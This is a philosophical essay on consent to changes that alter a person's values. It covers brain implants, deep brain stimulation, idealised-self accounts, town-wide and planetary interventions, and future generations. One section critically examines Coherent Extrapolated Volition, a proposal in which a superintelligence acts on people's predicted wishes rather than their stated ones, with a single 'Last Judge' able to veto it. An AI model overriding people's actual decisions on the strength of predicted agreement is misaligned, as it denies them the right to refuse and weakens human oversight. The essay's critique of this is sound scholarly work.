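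One could try to rule out all such approval by holding that a fact which depends on your doing something can't justify your doing it. Harman considers this rule in a note and doubts that it captures everything that goes wrong. She raises the possibility of reasonable aversions, the reverse of a mother's attachment, which would make a person regret what was in fact the best choice. She leaves open whether any exist, but if they do, someone could know that she will later prefer refusal whether or not she refuses, and still be wrong to refuse.

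The rule still suggests asking whether people who made the opposite choice regret it. If Harman had gone to the film, she would probably have regretted not working, so she didn't need to finish the paper to approve of finishing it. Ruth could ask people who turned down the implant whether they are sorry they did. The device would not have influenced their judgement, and if most of them regretted refusing, that would be much better evidence for the operation than the gladness of people who had it. If they are as content as the users, she will have learned mainly that people tend to like the lives they have.

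The person deciding also can't go by which self would be more strongly glad of the choice. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely making ends meet and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she doesn't have the child, she will be glad in the mild way people are glad of a prudent decision. If she does, she will be intensely glad, but that intensity will come from her love for the child and isn't evidence that having it was the better choice.

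Later approval is worth more when it agrees with what the person wanted beforehand. In *Becoming more oneself?*, a study of 18 people who received deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, 13 regarded the changes in how they felt, thought and acted as part of their recovery and felt that they had become more themselves. Four thought they hadn't changed significantly, and one felt less herself. These patients had a disorder that dominated their lives, so relief from it was probably good by their old values as well as their new ones, whereas Ruth's friendships weren't a problem she wanted to fix. The changes the patients described were also in how they behaved and expressed themselves, not in their convictions or moral outlook.

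### The patient who chose to be manic

Deep brain stimulation passes a current into the brain through electrodes. Doctors can turn it down or off, so they can consult a patient in both states, which Ruth's surgeon can't do. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and his colleagues, describes a patient in the Netherlands who faced an unusually stark choice between the two.

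A 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease developed mania from brain stimulation three years after surgeons implanted the electrodes. A mood stabiliser didn't relieve it. His behaviour became chaotic and megalomaniac, he ran up serious debts, and he lost the capacity to make decisions. When the doctors adjusted the settings, his mood and judgement returned to normal, but his movement became so much worse that he was bedridden. According to a later account by Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), the margin for adjusting his treatment shrank as the disease progressed, until there was none. He could live in a nursing home, clear-headed but barely able to move, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well.

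The doctors judged the patient competent when he wasn't being stimulated, so they asked him to choose then. He chose the stimulation and the psychiatric ward, and the hospital admitted him under a legal commitment, as he wished.

His reasons are uncertain. The philosopher Kraemer suggested that he may have felt authentic in the stimulated state and alienated without it. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* objects that this is speculative because it rests on her interpretation, not on anything the patient said. He may have found it unbearable to lie in bed unable to move.

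That second possibility shows that the unstimulated state was not a neutral one to choose in, since a man who is suffering badly may accept almost anything that ends the suffering. Still, he had lived in both states, so he knew much more than Ruth does about what he was choosing, even if his memory of the mania was patchy. The consent gap was probably small, and the remaining question was whose answer to act on.

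The doctors let the unstimulated man decide because he had capacity, and they had no other reason that would help Ruth. They couldn't have chosen him as the earlier self, because the manic state had come both before and after the calm one. Both of Ruth's selves have capacity, so the doctors' reason can't be used to choose between them.

*On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes a fictional woman who has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and has recently learned that she has bowel cancer. Surgeons offer her a simple operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer, or a harder one that would try to remove it. When the stimulator is on, her mood is low and the harder operation seems intolerable, but when it is off, she feels confident that she could manage it. In both states, she understands the options and can weigh them. Researchers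 have observed changes in risk aversion in real Parkinson's patients who have this treatment.

Meier and D'Sa propose that doctors ask such patients twice, once with the stimulator on and once with it off. If the answers match, the stimulation hasn't affected the decision. If they differ, the doctors have to find out which answer is more authentic, and Meier and D'Sa suggest five ways to do so. They cite the Dutch case to warn against assuming that a patient thinks best with the device on. Assuming that a patient thinks best with it off would be no safer. Another of their invented patients has severe epilepsy and can follow a complex decision only while the stimulator prevents her seizures.

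Asking twice is better than asking once because it reveals a conflict that a single conversation would miss, but it is possible only if the treatment's effects wear off within a reasonable time. The effects of deep brain stimulation wear off within a few hours at most, although some scarring and minor long-term changes in the brain may remain. Many psychiatric drugs take too long to wear off for this to be practical, and the effects of surgery that destroys brain tissue are permanent, as are those of Ruth's implant. Even if her surgeon could switch it off for an afternoon, two capable versions of Ruth might give sincere but opposite answers, and the second conversation would only confirm what the table already shows.

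### Why a change of identity is not an ordinary side effect

Doctors are usually advised to tell patients about possible changes of identity along with everything else they disclose. Witt (2017), in *Identity change and informed consent*, argues that this is a serious mistake, because it suggests that patients can treat a change in who they are like a normal side effect. "Identity" is best read loosely here, as character and outlook, since the patient is still the same individual after treatment.

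Suppose Ruth's consent form lists a risk of infection and, on the next line, a risk of losing interest in old friends. She can weigh the infection by her dislike of being ill, which she will have before and after the operation. Losing interest in her friends is a serious loss to her now, but afterwards it may seem like a relief. Listing it as a risk implicitly adopts the earlier self's point of view, and leaving it off adopts the later self's. A better form would include how people like her regard the change beforehand, how users regard it later, and the fact that the implant itself accounts for some of the difference.

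In *Identity change and informed consent*, Witt proposes an alternative, a "perspective-sensitive account", which he says allows patients to reflect systematically on such interventions and give valid consent to them. If he is right, a change in values doesn't make consent impossible. Ruth can consider the operation from both points of view and then give or refuse permission herself. But she has to know enough about the later point of view to consider it, and the first recipient may not.

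### Directives that bind a later self

An advance directive is a statement of the treatment a person wants, or doesn't want, if she later becomes unable to decide. In a self-binding directive, she also asks others to hold her to her present choice even if she objects at the time. Someone with bipolar disorder, for example, might ask her doctors to treat her during her next manic episode, whatever she says then.

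There is a good case for honouring that request, because she is likely to lack capacity during the episode, and afterwards her usual values return and she can say whether the doctors did right. The Dutch patient also made his choice while competent, for a period when he wouldn't be, but nobody could expect him to become calm again and confirm it as long as the stimulator stayed on.

Ruth's later self would have neither feature. Suppose surgeons couldn't remove her implant but could disable it with a second operation. Before getting the implant, she signs a directive telling them to disable it if she ever goes six months without seeing her oldest friend. When she has gone seven months, the surgeons propose the operation and she refuses. She remembers signing, understands what they propose, and thinks she was frightened back then of something she didn't understand. The operation would be a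 serious intrusion into the body of a capable adult who doesn't permit it. People can normally withdraw consent before the act takes place, and it is hard to see why she should lose that right because she has changed.

So the authority to permit an operation belongs to the person as she is when the surgeon operates. Ruth's earlier self can permit the first operation, but only her later self can permit the second. Premise 4 is right that later approval comes too late to permit the implant, but that doesn't give her earlier self's values authority over the rest of her life.

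Bodies may be a special case. Pettigrew's Fernando can opt into a binding scheme that will give 10% of his pension to effective charities once he retires, though he knows that by then he would prefer to give the money to his children. Pettigrew compares him to a young Russian nobleman in a story of Parfit's, who expects to inherit large estates and means to give the land to the peasants. The nobleman fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's agreement, and he makes her promise never to agree. Both men bind a later self who will be competent. That seems more acceptable than operating on someone who refuses, perhaps because people often give away money irrevocably and such a gift can be enforced without touching the giver.

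The limit that Ruth might set at the start of her ten yearly upgrades could work the same way. If she passes it and begs for the next upgrade, the surgeon can refuse without violating her right not to be operated on against her will, and she has no right to an upgrade from this surgeon. It is harder to say whether the surgeon should refuse, because a capable patient is asking for something she now understands very well. Her earlier instruction at least gives the surgeon a reason to ask why she thinks it was wrong.

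## Consent by a better-informed version of oneself

Ruth's earlier self has never lived with the implant, and her later self judges it by values that the implant altered. Instead of consulting either, one could ask what Ruth would accept if she knew everything relevant and reasoned without error. This imagined Ruth is her *idealised self*. If her idealised self would agree to the operation, the surgeon has Ruth's *hypothetical consent*, which is consent that someone would give under stated conditions but has not given.

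### Full-information accounts of a person's good

The idealised self comes from a debate about what is good for a person. Some philosophers think this depends on what she wants, but people often want things because they are ignorant. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. On a *full-information account*, what is good for her is what she would want if she knew all the facts. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) explains part of the appeal. If a person's good depends on her own motivations, it is clear why she cares about it.

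Richard Brandt gave an influential version in 1979. As Murphy (1999) recounts, Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. If Ruth wanted the implant only because she had overestimated what it does for memory, her desire would probably not survive.

But a fully informed person has different needs. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and has no wish to look. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, solves this by treating the idealised self as an adviser. He imagines A+, a version of an actual person, A, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. For Railton, what is good for A is what A+ would want himself to want if he were in A's position.

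Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and would want himself to drink clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place. The advice is easy to accept because both want Lonnie to feel better. It is less clear what Ruth and Ruth-Plus would both want, since the operation would change what Ruth wants.

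### Whether one mind can compare the lives

To advise Ruth, Ruth-Plus has to know what each life is like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this makes the approach unworkable. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, co-written by the user crazy88, his argument rests on two claims: that some lives can be evaluated only by someone who has experienced them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

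Suppose Ruth-Plus lives the lives in sequence and remembers each one. If she lives the implanted life first, she begins the ordinary one remembering how it felt to follow several conversations at once. An evening with one old friend may then bore her, though it doesn't bore Ruth. If she lives the ordinary life first and follows it into old age, she enters the implanted life with forty years of memories that no real user has. With ten lives, there are more than three and a half million possible orders, and each might produce a different verdict.

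Ruth-Plus could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. She would then remember both loving the choir and finding it dull, but suddenly recalling a life from a very different outlook may be quite unlike living it. Her verdict will also depend on the values she holds when she compares the lives, and by then she is neither Ruth nor the implant's user.

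Sobel adds that the process might drive the adviser mad, or that she might find Ruth so limited by comparison that she thinks Ruth would be better off dead. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* dismisses these worries as treating the adviser too much like a human being. That is a fair answer to the worry about madness, but an adviser who is hardly human is a strange authority on what would be good for Ruth. Sobel, as quoted by Murphy, argues that our limitations "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do.

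Gwern's main reply is that Sobel's argument works only if the adviser must never make a mistake. People often compare lives imperfectly, and we don't usually think the comparisons are worthless. Gwern also cites a thesis by Anton Tupa, who argues that an adviser could assess a life from facts about it without taking the point of view of the person living it.

These replies help. A definition of what is good for people has to be right in every case, but Ruth needs help with only one comparison, and an adviser who was usually right would be worth hearing. An adviser might also find the two lives equally good. Railton allows for such ties, which would leave the choice to Ruth. It is harder to see how she or the surgeon could tell whether an imagined adviser's verdict was good, because checking it would require knowledge they lack.

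### Why Ruth should listen to her adviser

Suppose Ruth-Plus does manage the comparison and recommends the operation. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that Ruth may have no reason to care. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her better-informed self has to feel for her friends to grasp how much this hurts them. But if the woman has no empathy, she may not care what that better-informed self wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order chocolate pie.

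Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. To appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of stubborn insensitivity, the adviser would have to change personality to suit each, and might then have no settled personality from which to prefer either. Norlin points out that Rosati doesn't prove this impossible. But Rosati's first argument doesn't depend on the second, because even if Ruth-Plus could exist, someone would have to explain why her preferences have authority over Ruth.

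Railton's adviser model answers part of this. Lonnie-Plus doesn't recommend what he would enjoy himself, and he considers how much Lonnie will dislike clear fluids. An adviser who loves chocolate can likewise tell someone who hates it to order the lemon tart. But Ruth is asking which tastes to have. Whether Ruth-Plus relies on Ruth's present tastes or the ones Ruth would acquire, she sides with either the earlier or the later self. Railton also admits in a note that the better-informed self may be psychologically unable to set his own desires aside, and that giving a person so much information may change the interests one is trying to discover.

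He could add that the adviser's word doesn't make anything good for Ruth. On his account, facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make the fluids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus only detects those facts. A reader commenting on Gwern's post quotes the philosopher David Enoch, who uses a watch to show why this matters. We have reason to keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would do no harm. So a better-informed adviser is a better guide to anything that is settled independently of her, such as whether Lonnie is dehydrated or how likely the implant is to cause an infection. It is much less clear that anything about Ruth settles whether she should love her choir or medieval land records.

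Other critics think Rosati ties a person's good too closely to what that person cares about. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments Rosati offers for the view that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it, and concludes that none succeeds. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motivations include her ideals about what kind of person to be, so a full-information account can include them. This would help someone like Giang, who wishes he could enjoy frivolity, but Ruth has no ideal that the implant would help her meet. If Sarch is right, the changed life might be good for Ruth even though she couldn't care about it beforehand. That would be a reason to recommend the operation, but it wouldn't show that she permits it.

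Using Ruth-Plus to close the consent gap creates a new gap between her and Ruth. Learning what the changed life is like has altered Ruth-Plus, and Ruth can't fully understand her. Ruth-Plus can also think far better than the implant would allow, so Ruth would be relying on a self even stranger than the one she was worried about becoming. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that what a fully informed self could reasonably want for a person is limited by what she could reliably convey. Ruth-Plus can convey the infection rate, but if she can't convey why the land records are fascinating, that fascination can't support her advice.

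### Idealising only part of the way

Murphy suggests that a more modest information requirement for the adviser might avoid both Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. Norlin proposes that the adviser know all that the person is capable of knowing, rather than "all there is to know".

There could be several better-informed versions of Ruth. The first knows the correct odds and has met several users who regret the operation. The second has also spent a year thinking it over and arguing with people on both sides. The third has lived with the implant for ten years. Ruth would recognise the first two as herself and have good reason to trust them. But the surgeon doesn't need to imagine what they would say, because Ruth can learn the odds, meet the users and take the year herself. The third knows what the first two don't, but she is Ruth's later self again.

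So the idealised self keeps her authority only if she stays similar to Ruth, but she has to become less like Ruth to learn what Ruth most needs to know. A small amount of idealisation is usually enough for a change of circumstances, such as home dialysis, but probably not for a change of values.

Railton hopes to get from the actual person to her better-informed self in small steps. We can often say how a person's desires would change if she learned one more fact, and a large change in belief may be a long series of such changes. He calls it "a big 'if'" whether the order matters. Ruth might distrust the satisfied users if she met the regretful ones first, or think the regretful ones had been unlucky if she met them second. Her ten yearly upgrades had a similar problem, since she could accept each one and still end up with a result she would have rejected at the start.

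### Why hypothetical consent does not give permission

Even if all these problems were solved, and everyone agreed that a fully informed Ruth would accept the implant, the surgeon would still not have her permission. Ronald Dworkin (1973) makes the corresponding point about contracts in *The Original Position*, in discussing John Rawls's claim that principles of justice are those people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin holds that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract at all, even a weak one. If a group has agreed in advance how to settle its disputes, that agreement is a powerful argument for settling them that way, but it isn't obvious why an agreement they would have made, but didn't, should count in the same way.

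The same is true of consent, because consenting is something a person does. If Ruth's neighbour takes her car without asking, he takes it without permission, even if she would happily have lent it to him. Her willingness may make his behaviour more reasonable and easier to forgive, but she is still entitled to complain that the decision was hers to make.

Hypothetical consent can still serve other purposes. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, defends it against the objection that it can't create obligations, arguing that it can justify moral and political principles. Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, separates two concerns about autonomy, *sovereignty* (roughly, having the final say over one's own life) and *non-alienation* (living in line with one's own deep commitments). An unconscious patient can't exercise her sovereignty, but asking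 what she would have agreed to helps doctors avoid treating her in ways that go against what she cares about.

Ruth is awake, so the surgeon can ask her. If she refuses, the surgeon can't overrule her by saying that Ruth-Plus would have agreed. If she accepts but the surgeon has good reason to think that a better-informed Ruth would refuse, the surgeon may decline to operate, because declining needs nobody's permission. Hypothetical consent is therefore a better reason for holding back than for going ahead.

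### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considers how to direct a *superintelligence*, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. He suggests that it should act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would model people's minds, predict how their wishes would develop, and act where those wishes agreed. The procedure is only meant to be a starting point, because people's predicted wishes could include replacing it.

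In the simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Box B seems to be what he really wants. In a comment on crazy88's post, Yudkowsky describes a similar case, in which a man is about to drink bleach that he thinks is water. The AI can replace the man's false belief with its own accurate one. As with Lonnie, this works because the man's values don't change.

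Harder cases need more extrapolation. Yudkowsky uses *distance* to mean how difficult it would be to explain the result to the present person. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would agree only after long education and argument. At a long distance, she would find the result incomprehensible. The Ruth who has met the regretful users is a short distance away, while Ruth-Plus may be a long distance away.

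Yudkowsky recognises that our future selves' wishes carry less authority the more distant those selves are from us, and at first proposes that the AI should heed their objections more readily than their approval. If our unimaginably distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. This fits how consent works, since refusing requires much less understanding than permitting. Later in the essay, though, he decides that the rule may not belong in the starting design, because it could make the programmers' first attempt too hard to improve.

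Sobel's objection applies here too, because a person's extrapolated self depends on when the extrapolation starts and which way it goes. crazy88 and a co-author suggest a parliament, borrowing the idea from Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of the person, and some of them would vote and trade with one another. This spares each member from having to live several lives and forget them, but it also means that no member can compare her life with all the others. If most of the possible lives would drive the person insane, most members of a randomly selected parliament would be insane. The post defends the procedure on the grounds that it doesn't define what is good for anyone and only has to be accurate enough to produce a good place to live. That is a reasonable answer to Sobel, but it lowers the standard for a decision that might be very hard to reverse.

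Rosati asks why people should obey these strangers. Yudkowsky largely agrees that they needn't. He writes that the extrapolated volition has no moral authority and that nobody is obliged to change their opinions to match it. He could imagine handing the world to an incomprehensible volition, but he would want a comprehensible reason for doing so. But an AI that acted on the extrapolated volition would affect people whether or not they accepted the volition's authority, so they would need a reason to let the AI act on it as well as a reason to believe it.

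They also wouldn't have given permission. Yudkowsky accepts this limit in everyday life. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision stands, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of meddling. But he thinks it would be close to murder to give Fred a genie that warned him about a fatal wish and then granted it. A more reliable predictor would remove one objection to overruling Fred, the risk of getting his wishes wrong, but predicting that he would agree is not the same as getting his agreement. Yudkowsky can reply that someone has to choose what a superintelligence will do and that any choice of the programmers' own would be worse. That may justify his proposal as the least bad option, but it doesn't show that people have consented to it.

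Yudkowsky also considers a safeguard, a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and say only yes or no. But even a good future would probably horrify people today, much as many Americans of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage in 2000. The judge is in Ruth's position before the operation. If the judge rejects whatever seems repellent, he may block moral progress, but if he defers to the extrapolated selves, he is no longer checking them. Yudkowsky would let the programmers refuse to start the system but not steer it towards an outcome they preferred, so a few people could actually refuse, while everyone else's consent would only be predicted.

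## Whether a whole population can give informed consent

Ruth's surgeon needs only her permission and can ask her for it. Suppose instead that her town of 10,000 adults is considering adding a compound to the drinking water that would permanently affect everyone the way the implant affects its users. Nine thousand of the adults want this, but Ruth and 999 others do not.

### Giving everyone a veto

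Under the medical rule, Ruth alone could stop the plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that informed consent gives a single non-expert patient a veto over some interventions, even when many doctors disagree. That is tolerable in a clinic because other patients can still have the operation if one refuses. In the town, Ruth's refusal would deny the compound to 9,000 people who want it.

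Giving everyone a veto would also stop ordinary activities as well as unusual projects like this one, since almost everything people do puts somebody at slight risk. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, observes that you could forbid anyone to drive in your town because they might run you over, and they could forbid you to heat your house with coal because the smoke might harm them. He calls the result "a society of stalemates". Even if each of the 10,000 residents independently had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

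The council could replace the veto with a vote. Ruth would be informed and could object, but if she lost, she would receive the compound anyway. She would no longer have the right to refuse it for herself, which is what made her consent to the implant worth asking for. The town therefore has to choose between keeping a veto that blocks almost every large change and holding a vote that doesn't amount to informed consent.

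Hansson later argues that informed consent is the wrong model for dealing with groups, though it may suit a company's dealings with an individual customer or employee. Besides the veto, he objects that nobody can say precisely who belongs to an affected group. The town's water, for example, also reaches commuters and visitors. He also objects that asking for consent invites people to accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should have helped shape it. Residents involved earlier might have asked for a compound that wears off.

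But giving up the veto leaves individuals exposed. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. One option is to send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying. The other is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.1% chance of dying. On average, the first option kills 0.9 people and the second kills ten, but Hansson thinks a rational decision-maker could still refuse to sacrifice the repairman. The choice would be much less difficult if the repairman volunteered.

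*Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, describes two conflicting principles for deciding when it is acceptable to expose someone to a risk. The collectivist principle requires only that the risk be outweighed by a benefit to anybody, which can violate individual rights. The individualist principle requires that the greater benefit go to the person who bears the risk, which lets a minority block social progress. The compound makes even the individualist principle hard to apply, because whether Ruth benefits overall may depend on whether she is asked before or after she drinks the water.

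The philosopher Jukka Varelius defends a version of group consent against the veto objection. He thinks a veto is sometimes right for groups. Where it isn't, he would give each person a say in proportion to what she has at stake. For example, someone who owns land that means nothing to her shouldn't be able to forbid its use if other people need it to survive.

Suppose each of the 9,000 residents in favor has a stake of 1 and each of the 1,000 opponents has a stake of 5. The plan goes ahead by 9,000 to 5,000. If the opponents' stakes are 10, they block it by 10,000 to 9,000. Weighting votes by stake seems fairer than counting them equally, but in the first case the people with the most to lose still get the compound against their will. Varelius's method is a fair and useful way to overrule people, but it doesn't obtain their permission. Measuring the stakes is also a problem, because a resident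 who would lose her attachment to her friends has a large stake by her present values and perhaps none by her later ones.

### Three models of consent for solar geoengineering

Ruth could drink bottled water or move away, but nobody could move away from the reflective particles that solar geoengineering would put into the upper atmosphere.

Anyone asking the world for informed consent to solar geoengineering would have to report that the experts disagree. *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026) quotes David Keith, a geophysicist who thinks that decades of research have turned up few significant new risks and that the harms look small compared with the benefits. He is referring to relatively small amounts of reflection, balanced between the hemispheres, and he accepts that concerns about governance are legitimate. Church (2026), in *Développements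 récents en géo-ingénierie solaire*, argues that nobody can test the effects without using the technology for a long time on a large scale. If she is right, the planet has the same problem as Ruth with her headset, since an informative preview would already be the real thing. Roberts (2026), in *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*, also mentions a factor-of-two disagreement about basic aerosol physics.

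What it would take to get the world's consent depends on what counts as consent. Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, discusses three models.

Ruth gives her surgeon *explicit consent*. Getting explicit consent to put particles in the stratosphere would require asking every person alive, explaining deeply uncertain risks, and making sure that each answer was voluntary even though no one could opt out. Because the effects may last for generations, it would also require asking people who don't exist yet. Wong adds that consenting to an institution wouldn't be enough, because legitimate institutions can make illegitimate decisions. People would apparently have to consent to each decision separately.

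Officials infer *implied consent* from behaviour. If people already accept a technology about as risky as geoengineering, or their market choices show that they tolerate that much risk, officials conclude that they accept geoengineering too. This requires a common scale of risk, which is hard to construct when nobody knows the probabilities. It also assumes that people's values are the same in different parts of life and stable over time. Wong worries that the experts who do the measuring would end up deciding for everyone else. The assumption of stable values fits the town especially badly, because the compound would change the values by which residents accept the risks of driving.

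*Hypothetical consent* would be the easiest kind to use, since nobody has to be asked. The imagined choosers might be perfectly rational people in an ideal world, or ordinary people with scarce resources and unequal power. Wong doubts that people with different religions and different ideas of a good life would all accept the same starting conditions. And if the conditions are fair enough to justify a decision, their fairness alone may justify it, which would make the imagined consent redundant. Hansson thinks that even in an imagined meeting, cautious and bold people would use different rules for dealing with uncertainty, and that nobody has shown they would agree.

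Most discussion of geoengineering relies on explicit consent. The Oxford Principles, a leading set of guidelines, recommend that researchers notify and consult the people their work affects and ideally obtain their prior informed consent. Wong thinks this preference comes from participatory democracy, a political ideal in which decisions are legitimate to the extent that the people subject to them have deliberated and agreed. Someone who favours representative democracy might be satisfied if people would accept the institutions that decide. Wong borrows Steve Rayner's idea that explicit consent goes with direct democracy, implied consent with markets and hypothetical consent with hierarchies. So a critic who calls geoengineering undemocratic because nobody can opt out is assuming one account of democracy and needs to defend it.

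Wong is right about this, but that doesn't show that the other two models supply the missing permission. His paper is mainly about what makes a decision legitimate. He treats the question of when it is morally permissible to put a particular person at risk as separate, and mostly sets it aside. A parliament may have the right to decide for people who never agreed, but that is different from having their consent. Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, whom Wong discusses, seem to have moved towards this view. In 2009 they wanted informed consent to be one of the norms for geoengineering research, but by 2013 they had replaced it with the legitimacy of the institutions in charge.

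Some positions fall between a veto for everyone and no veto at all. Hands Off Mother Earth's *HOME manifesto* (2025), written by opponents of geoengineering, invokes Indigenous Peoples' collective right to "free, prior and informed consent". Wong quotes Kyle Whyte's proposal that the consent process follow each people's own customary laws. Because each people would decide as a group, far fewer parties would have to consent, though a member who disagreed with her community could still be overruled. *The Dark Sun Network* instead proposes to govern the technology through a network built from the bottom up. It requires the network to respect non-domination, which roughly means that nobody should be subject to another's unchecked power.

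### Overriding a refusal

Refusing is easier to organise than consenting. According to LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*, a start-up called Make Sunsets began launching balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Mexico and the United States in 2022. The quantities were too small to affect the climate measurably, but the Mexican government banned such releases above its territory in response. In the UK and Sweden, universities cancelled planned geoengineering experiments after local and civil society groups objected. Church reports that in April 2026 the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deploying geoengineering, and that African ministers and a growing number of small Pacific island states support an agreement never to use it.

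Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, argue that others can override such a refusal when the people refusing are primary contributors to the emissions that geoengineering is meant to counteract. This argument has some merit, since a factory owner who has poisoned a village's well has a weak claim to veto a filter for it.

But the villagers also drink from the well, and they haven't agreed to the filter. Particles in the stratosphere would affect everyone, so even if the big emitters were overruled, everyone else's permission would still be needed. By this argument the European Union, historically one of the largest emitters, might lose its say, but the Pacific islands would keep theirs. Large emitters also have citizens who emit very little, including small children. And a person can lose the standing to complain without having given permission. A driver who injures a pedestrian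 may owe her a great deal, but a surgeon can't take one of his kidneys for her unless he agrees.

### Whether a society can be transformed

A town does not seem able to have a transformative experience in Paul's sense. Its residents would learn what it is like to live with wider attention, but on most views the town itself has no experiences.

A town does have laws, customs and priorities, though, and these can change even if no resident does. Suppose the old people love the choir and the young grow up indifferent to it. In sixty years few people in the town will care about choral music, even though nobody has changed their mind. *Expanding transformative experience* (2019) argues that many individual transformative experiences also build up gradually over long periods. So a society can go through something like a personal transformation, although only its members can experience it.

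The evidence gets worse when everyone changes at once. Ruth could check the implant by talking to a user's brother, or to people who had turned it down. After a few months of treated water, the town would have no unchanged people to ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Pip, the poor boy in *Great Expectations* who comes into money and can't explain to his past self what his new position is like. It adds that people in one social group generally find it very hard to convey their experience to people in another. Nobody in the town would have this trouble, because every resident would have changed, and so nobody would need an explanation or be in a position to notice a loss.

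The council could record beforehand how often residents saw their friends, so that residents could later measure the decline. But they might measure it accurately and still conclude that it didn't matter.

A change this widespread also changes the consequences of refusing. Suppose Ruth sticks to bottled water. The courts may come to expect interpreters who can follow several conversations at once, and her friends may lose interest in her. In the earlier illustration, she valued staying as she was at 50 and the changed life at 56 on average. If staying the same in a changed town is worth only 35 to her, the advantage of changing grows from 6 points to 21. She then has much more reason to give in, even though nobody has threatened her and the changed life is no better than before.

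Changing together has one advantage. If Ruth alone has the implant, she may grow apart from her oldest friend, but if both of them change, they may change in the same way and stay close. The council could also preserve some of the evidence by leaving one district on untreated water for ten years, so that its residents could judge the others by the old values and report what they see. It could not exempt a district from a change made through the stratosphere.

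### People who do not exist yet

The compound might also affect people who can't vote on it. If it altered eggs and sperm, residents would pass the change on to their descendants, as with germ-line genetic engineering. Some critics reject germ-line engineering because future generations haven't consented to it. *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* (Gunderson, 2008) argues that appeals to their consent give no reason to restrict it.

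People who don't exist yet can't consent. Gunderson thinks it is equally confused to say that they are failing to consent and to treat this as an objection. Their later approval would come too late, as Ruth's would.

Perhaps we could ask what future generations would agree to. That can work for an unconscious patient whose family knows her values, but we know little about what people will value several generations from now, partly because technologies we can't predict will shape those values. A proxy deciding for them would be guessing too. Fritz Allhoff suggests presuming consent to improvements in "primary goods", which are reasonable to want whatever else one wants, such as intelligence. Gunderson replies that for any such good, we can imagine someone who would reject it, and cites Jürgen Habermas's example that a better memory can be a curse for a person with things to forget.

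Gunderson argues that the impossibility of getting consent does not strengthen the case for a ban, because the right not to be treated without consent belongs to people who are in some sense able to consent. Doctors treat small children without their consent, for example. A ban on these grounds would also stop parents from sparing a child Tay-Sachs, a devastating genetic disease. The bioethicist Søren Holm points out that people already make choices with large effects on their descendants, such as which country to live in.

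Gunderson's argument seems right, but if the council can ignore the complaint that future residents haven't agreed to the compound, it also can't defend the compound by saying that they would agree. Future residents may still have other complaints. Someone who buries a bomb timed to explode in 150 years wrongs the people it kills because it kills them, not because they didn't consent.

Gunderson would replace consent with a test of how a change affects people's ability to reason about right and wrong and act accordingly. Engineering that helped someone suppress violent urges would count as an improvement, but deadening their empathy would not. The test gives a strong reason to object to a compound that made the residents' grandchildren indifferent to cruelty. It helps less with Ruth's other worries, because someone who cares only about medieval land records can still be an excellent moral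 agent.

### Industrialisation without consent

Industrialisation changed how people worked, where they lived and probably what they wanted from life, and nobody asked them first. Few adults in Britain could vote when it began. In the 1810s, textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machines that threatened their livelihoods, and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death.

Giving everyone a veto would have stopped industrialization. A single household downwind of a mill could have stopped the mill from running its steam engine, and the Luddites could have blocked the new machines without breaking them.

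Wong's other kinds of consent are no easier to find. People who moved to factory towns and bought cheap cotton did not clearly imply their agreement, since many had few other ways to make a living, and buying a shirt isn't agreeing to a new way of life for one's grandchildren. Hypothetical consent depends on whom one imagines. A handloom weaver who knew everything that was coming might well refuse, because he would lose his trade, while his great-granddaughter might accept.

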